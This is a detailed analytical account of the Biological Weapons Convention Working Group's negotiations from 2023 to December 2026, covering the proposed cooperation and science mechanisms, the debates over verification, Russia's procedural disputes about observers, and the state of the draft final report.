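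Russia ended the talks on the evening of 12 December, when it argued in a closed meeting that paragraph 16 of the Review Conference's decisions, on the Working Group's final report, also governed the two mechanisms. On this reading, the mechanisms had to wait until every other topic was complete. Meyer told the plenary the next morning that the mechanisms would then "at best" be "born old". Nearly 40 statements followed, many expressing regret over the lost progress, and CBW Events notes that none of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed its move. The session closed without even a procedural report.

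Russia's interpretation had some basis, since the Review Conference did not expressly provide for two separate sets of recommendations, but the evidence favours its opponents. The mechanisms have their own paragraphs in the Final Document, and the schedule that all delegations accepted in March 2023 gave them special days only in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that states parties expected to settle them early. Bencini, who had presided over the adoption of the text, rejected Russia's reading, and 39 states, including the United States, set out their own in a joint paper. But Russia may not have been the only obstacle. A Special Conference would in practice have needed consensus, so Iran's position, if it held, would also have blocked adoption.

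The mechanisms then returned to the general negotiation. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) shows how much of the 2023 outline remained, and the 2026 drafts added more detail to it.

| Element | August 2023 | Drafts and discussions, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: large body | Committee of all states parties | Advisory Group of all states parties |
| Cooperation: small body | Steering group of 15 | Steering Group of up to 20 states |
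| Cooperation: project money | Fund open to states parties and other donors | Voluntary trust fund; donors other than states parties in dispute |
| Science: large body | Open part of a hybrid, powers unsettled | Review Group of all states parties |
| Science: small body | Smaller panel, size and selection unsettled | Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts |
| Science: reports | No common view | Yearly reports, with a five-year compilation for the Review Conference |

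The Working Group missed its target date when its December 2025 session closed without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). It made better progress in 2026. In February delegates agreed to pay for the Reporting Committee's experts from assessed contributions, which answered the worry about richer countries. They also adopted a paragraph on cost-sharing, perhaps the most divisive part of the cooperation mechanism six months earlier, after India consulted on the wording. CBW Events describes a further argument over whether large donors should be allowed to observe the Steering Group. Some thought this would give donors too much influence, while others thought donors would not contribute without it.

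In August 2026 delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, the main dispute over Article X, by recalling understandings from earlier Review Conferences. One of its sub-paragraphs remained open. The United States, a sponsor of the 2023 trust fund proposal, now objected to text that would let donors other than states parties contribute. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. India pointed out that the fund had already moved from assessed to voluntary contributions to reach consensus.

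The chair set aside two issues that affect both mechanisms: where consensus should apply, and what the annual Meeting of States Parties may decide. Delegates had raised both issues in August 2023. All the agreed wording is provisional, and CBW Events explains that no state party has to stand by it unless all states parties accept the whole report. The Working Group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days, according to UNODA.

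## The December 2023 session on verification and the dispute over observers

At the third session, from 4 to 8 December 2023, delegates discussed confidence-building on Monday, verification from Tuesday to Thursday, and organization and finance on Friday. They again finished without recommendations. The verification debate was exploratory and fairly calm. Most of the trouble came from a procedural dispute over whether observers such as the European Union may address meetings. The same dispute wrecked the Meeting of States Parties the following week.

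### Confidence-building returns

On 30 November the Implementation Support Unit announced that a record 100 states parties had sent in their yearly returns, according to BWPP's *Confidence-building and transparency* (2023). Some speakers thought the recent rise came more from help with preparing returns than from the 2011 revision of the forms.

States parties have never agreed how to use the information. Many insist that the returns are not a basis for judging compliance, while others value them as a way to understand each other's activities. Proposals to improve the forms involve a trade-off, because shorter forms might attract more returns but would contain less information.

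Uganda proposed in WP.7 to align the returns with the health security assessments that governments already prepare, so that officials could use the same data for both. Russia's WP.4 would add questions about animal vaccine plants and about military biomedical work that a state carries out abroad. Russia referred repeatedly to Ukraine when it introduced the paper, and other delegations responded with points of order. Russia was still pressing its proposal on overseas military laboratories in August 2026, when delegates agreed on compromise wording for the confidence-building part of the draft report.

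BWPP's *Working Group discussions on confidence-building and transparency* (2023) records strong emphasis on the view that returns cannot replace verification. Several speakers still wanted to improve the returns, since a verification treaty could take years to negotiate and more years to enter into force. One new suggestion was to make them mandatory. Voluntary measures such as peer review, in which a government invites foreign officials to examine how it implements the treaty, are more contentious. Critics say they distract from verification and create false assurance, while supporters see them as trials for a later system.

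### What delegates meant by verification

The three days on verification began with a discussion of what "compliance" and "verification" mean. On one view, verification is the means and compliance the end. On another, states have a duty to comply, and verification tests whether they do. Two months earlier, UNIDIR (2023) had published a primer that began with elements of a working definition, but delegates had not adopted one.

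They also disagreed about the purpose of verification. It could let a government demonstrate its own compliance, assure it that others were complying, or deter cheating. The purpose affects the design. Invited visits may be enough for a government that wants to show its laboratories, but they would do little to deter cheating by a government that hides them.

According to BWPP's *Working Group discussions on compliance and verification* (2023), delegates broadly accepted that no single technique would suffice, as VEREX had found thirty years earlier. They also saw that they could not copy the nuclear or chemical systems. A few living cells can grow into a large batch, so counting stocks is of little use to an inspector. One speaker pointed instead to the monitoring of nuclear tests, which combines very different kinds of technical data.

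The Friends of the Chair for verification proposed that any new arrangement should be "politically palatable", "technologically feasible" and "financially viable and sustainable". The political criterion matters most because the Working Group decides by consensus.

Delegations had not agreed on an end point for the work, and they also disagreed about whether to start from the Ad Hoc Group's unfinished texts. A few wanted to resume negotiations from them, some preferred to review them for elements that were still useful, and others wanted to start over. Guthrie does not name the countries. Returning to the old draft would revive its many disputed passages, but starting over would discard what its negotiators had agreed.

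Nobody argued that legally binding measures were unnecessary. The disagreement was over whether every measure should be binding or only a core of them.

### The US case against routine inspections

In WP.9, the United States sharply distinguished verification measures, which must supply specific information to support a judgement, with significant confidence, on whether a state party is complying, from transparency measures, which only reduce doubts and suspicions. The yearly returns are transparency measures, and the United States suggested turning some or all of them into binding declarations.

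It opposed periodic inspections of biological facilities, for four reasons:

- Tens of thousands of sites have relevant equipment, organisms or skills, and the number is growing.
- A future organization could inspect very few of them each year.
- Inspectors would struggle to judge compliance even at those sites, because the same work can serve peaceful or hostile ends.
- A state could defeat the system by not declaring the sites where it makes weapons, which may be small and look ordinary from outside.

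The last point is strong, but it also applies to the mandatory declarations that the United States favoured. The United States would presumably answer that declarations are only meant to provide transparency. A defender of inspections could reply that regular visits would at least make it riskier to misuse large, well-equipped plants, which a country can't easily hide. BWPP reports that one delegation spoke against routine inspection of industry and that others supported it. It doesn't name the objector, but judging by WP.9, it was almost certainly the United States.

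The United States proposed a "toolbox" for cases where a state party has a specific concern and credible evidence. One tool would be rapid investigation of alleged biological attacks, including support for investigations by the UN Secretary-General. The findings could help a victim qualify for assistance under Article VII. For suspicious facilities, the United States mentioned the clarification procedures and on-site inspections found in other treaties, but left the details to later talks. It wanted safeguards for military and commercial secrets, and a way to deter abusive requests.

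This approach concentrates effort where there is already reason for suspicion, but somebody has to find the evidence first, which favours governments with capable intelligence services.

### The other positions

Lentzos describes the main rival papers. In WP.10, China set out its vision of a verification mechanism and argued that recent compliance disputes had made one urgent. In WP.11, Iran called for a legally binding framework, which it considered "essential to replacing unilateral approaches with a cooperative and enforceable mechanism". Two months earlier, at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, Iran had urged the United States to stop opposing a verification regime.

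Russia submitted two papers on the subject, WP.5 on the concepts and methods of a possible mechanism and WP.13 on the experience of VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group. Its objections to the alternatives are clearest in a paper it submitted the next week for the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance. The members opposed voluntary visits as a substitute for verification, international mechanisms that bypass the Security Council, and a UN Secretariat unit to investigate alleged attacks. The US idea of strengthening the Secretary-General's investigations therefore faced resistance from the start. Russia can veto action in the Security Council but not an investigation that the Secretary-General opens.

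Britain's WP.6 offered a conceptual framework for compliance, confidence-building and verification, with principles to guide the discussion. UNODA lists nine sponsors for WP.8, on key considerations for relaunching the verification debate: Denmark, Kenya, Malawi, Montenegro, Norway, Panama, Singapore, Thailand and Uruguay. They came from an unusually wide spread of regions for a subject on which states parties had long divided into blocs. WP.17, the EU's position on compliance and verification, appeared on Friday, a day after the debate on that topic ended. It affected the dispute over observers more than the verification talks.

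Damico said he intended to formulate recommendations on verification before his term ended in 2024. This was ambitious, given how much the papers differed.

### An agency and a staff of four

Friday's debate on institutions centred on Kazakhstan's proposal for an International Agency for Biological Safety, which its president first made in 2020. Delegations broadly welcomed either the agency or the chance to discuss it, though some feared duplication and they disagreed about whether the Security Council should oversee it. The existing Implementation Support Unit had four staff and could continue only if each Review Conference renewed it. BWPP's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023) reports wide support for the unit and suggestions to make it permanent. The unit depended on states parties' assessed contributions and received no UN funds. That income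 was unreliable. BWPP's *Organizational, institutional and financial aspects* (2023) quotes a 29 September letter in which the chair of the Meeting of States Parties complained that many countries had not yet paid for 2023. The Friends for this topic were preparing illustrative costs for the measures proposed under the other topics, which might have made some of the larger ideas easier to judge.

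### The allegations about Ukraine

Russia also used the sessions to repeat its accusation that the United States and Ukraine had carried out military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. It submitted a paper of questions in August and a paper of allegations (WP.3) in December. A week later it gave the Meeting of States Parties a 64-page report by a Russian parliamentary commission.

Ukraine called the claims "provocative, false and groundless". The United States replied in WP.12 that it had answered them at the 2022 consultative meeting and considered the matter closed. It added that on the first day of that meeting, before the United States and Ukraine had begun their joint presentation, Russia had shown selected delegations a draft statement declaring the answers inadequate. This is the US account, but the Security Council's 2022 rejection of Russia's request also counts against Russia.

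The accusations still helped prompt states parties to return to the subject of verification, according to Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. The Convention has no neutral body that can clear a government of a false charge or confirm a well-founded suspicion.

### Who may speak

The dispute over observers began on the first day of the August session. Russia raised a point of order about statements by non-governmental organizations, then another about opening the session with presentations from international bodies. When Damico gave the floor to the EU in the afternoon, Russia objected that an observer was speaking before states parties. According to BWPP's *The opening of the Second Session of the BWC Working Group* (2023), Damico suspended the meeting for 15 minutes, but the break lasted nearly two hours. He returned without a solution, so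 he asked whether any state party wished to speak. None did, and the EU read its statement.

On 4 December Russia proposed that international organizations should address meetings only in informal settings. Two delegations opposed this and none supported it. On the Friday evening, when delegates were due to adopt a routine report, Russia questioned the status of the EU's three working papers, all published that day. BWPP thought that Russia had phrased its objections to provoke EU members, and they reacted. At six o'clock the delegates had to move to a smaller room without interpreters. They eventually adopted a decision on the EU's presence and its ability to submit views in writing, and then adopted the report at 20.19.

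The Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday, 11 December, under Ambassador Cristian Espinosa Cañizares of Ecuador. Unlike the Working Group, it still had to adopt its rules of procedure. The draft programme, which had been available for two months, included an informal session for non-governmental organizations, customary since 1996. Russia wanted it removed. Nearly 40 delegations spoke and all disagreed with Russia, so Espinosa set the programme aside and turned to the rules.

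Russia would accept the rules only if the meeting applied them exactly as written. Rule 44 covers attendance by intergovernmental and non-governmental observers but doesn't mention speeches. Observers had spoken under informal understandings. Russia had interrupted NATO's statement at the 2022 Review Conference, and it argued that the statement had broken that practice. Leonardo Bencini, who had presided in 2022, denied this. BWPP's *The opening day of the BWC MSP* (2023) found no delegation that agreed with Russia's interpretation, though Cuba and Nicaragua called for consultations. Syria, a signatory, complained of a chorus from the "Global West". Most of the speakers were Western, but many were Latin American.

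Russia was right that Rule 44 gives observers no express right to speak. But the rule doesn't forbid them to speak either, and one disputed statement is a weak reason to abandon decades of practice. The majority had the better argument, but it didn't help them, because an informal understanding lasts only as long as nobody objects, and replacing it with a formal rule would take consensus.

The meeting held no plenary on Tuesday and resumed on Wednesday afternoon. BWPP reports that the meeting never adopted its programme of work or its rules, so Espinosa had to close it without them. He offered a short factual report and invited only technical corrections. Russia then objected to the proposed dates for 2024, which had been in circulation for months, and delegates moved a week of the Working Group's time from August to December. Russia also objected to the words "European Union" in the title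 of a paper that Japan had submitted for the G7, so the report lists the working papers without their titles. Delegates adopted the report at 20.48.

States parties lost their annual general debate and the chance to discuss reports on membership, finances and the work of the support unit. Many submitted their undelivered speeches as working papers, and the EU and non-governmental organizations left printed statements at the back of the room. Australia submitted a paper on behalf of 59 states on the value of including observers.

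Lentzos sees the episode partly as retaliation for NATO's harsh words in 2022. Guthrie agrees, but points out that Russia had raised similar objections in other disarmament bodies in Geneva. The tactic did not keep observers out permanently. BWPP's *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the opening formalities, including the decisions on observers, were brief.

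### Damico's count

The only substantive item at the Meeting of States Parties was Damico's report on the Working Group. He delivered it on Monday afternoon, and no discussion was allowed. He reported 34 meetings, 46 working papers, 13 panel discussions, and more than 430 delegates from around 120 states parties. The 34 meetings would correspond to 17 days with two meetings each, one in the morning and one in the afternoon.

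Damico also credited the Friends of the Chair with four "non-papers", or informal papers. The total is probably right, but the Friends appear to have written only two of them. Lentzos's notes on the August session list two papers by the Friends, one on each proposed mechanism, and two by Damico himself that compiled states' proposals. She adds that no informal paper of either kind appeared in December.

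### What followed

Damico promised the meeting "a very intense 2024" and an effort to reach "a safe harbour" by the end of that year. Meyer had taken over as chair by December 2024, when the attempt to set up the two mechanisms failed. After the Working Group missed its December 2025 target for a final report, it changed its calendar again, adding a session in February 2026 with days that had been scheduled for that August. BWPP's *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes modest progress at the February session, which ended with another draft.

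Since the draft report would leave verification to a new working group, delegates spent August 2026 negotiating what that group might discuss. CBW Events reports that they argued over whether any future arrangements could be "legally binding", a term the United States now questioned. In December 2023 no delegation had spoken against binding measures, and the United States had proposed binding declarations. India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all states parties. On the last day the Dutch facilitator offered a compromise that borrowed language from Article I, and delegates provisionally agreed on almost all the remaining sub-paragraphs listing subjects for discussion. The new group would have to choose between routine inspections and a toolbox.

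By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, either formally or in informal consultations. But two major issues, the role of consensus and the powers of the Meeting of States Parties, were still unresolved, and Iran and Russia had both raised objections in recent sessions. Bencini, on his last working day in Geneva, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether another forum, perhaps one based on the Geneva Protocol, would be more useful.

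The tenth session opened on 7 December 2026 with five days left to finish and adopt the report. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that biological weapons could cause "a catastrophe from which the world might never recover". The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also reminded them that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance.
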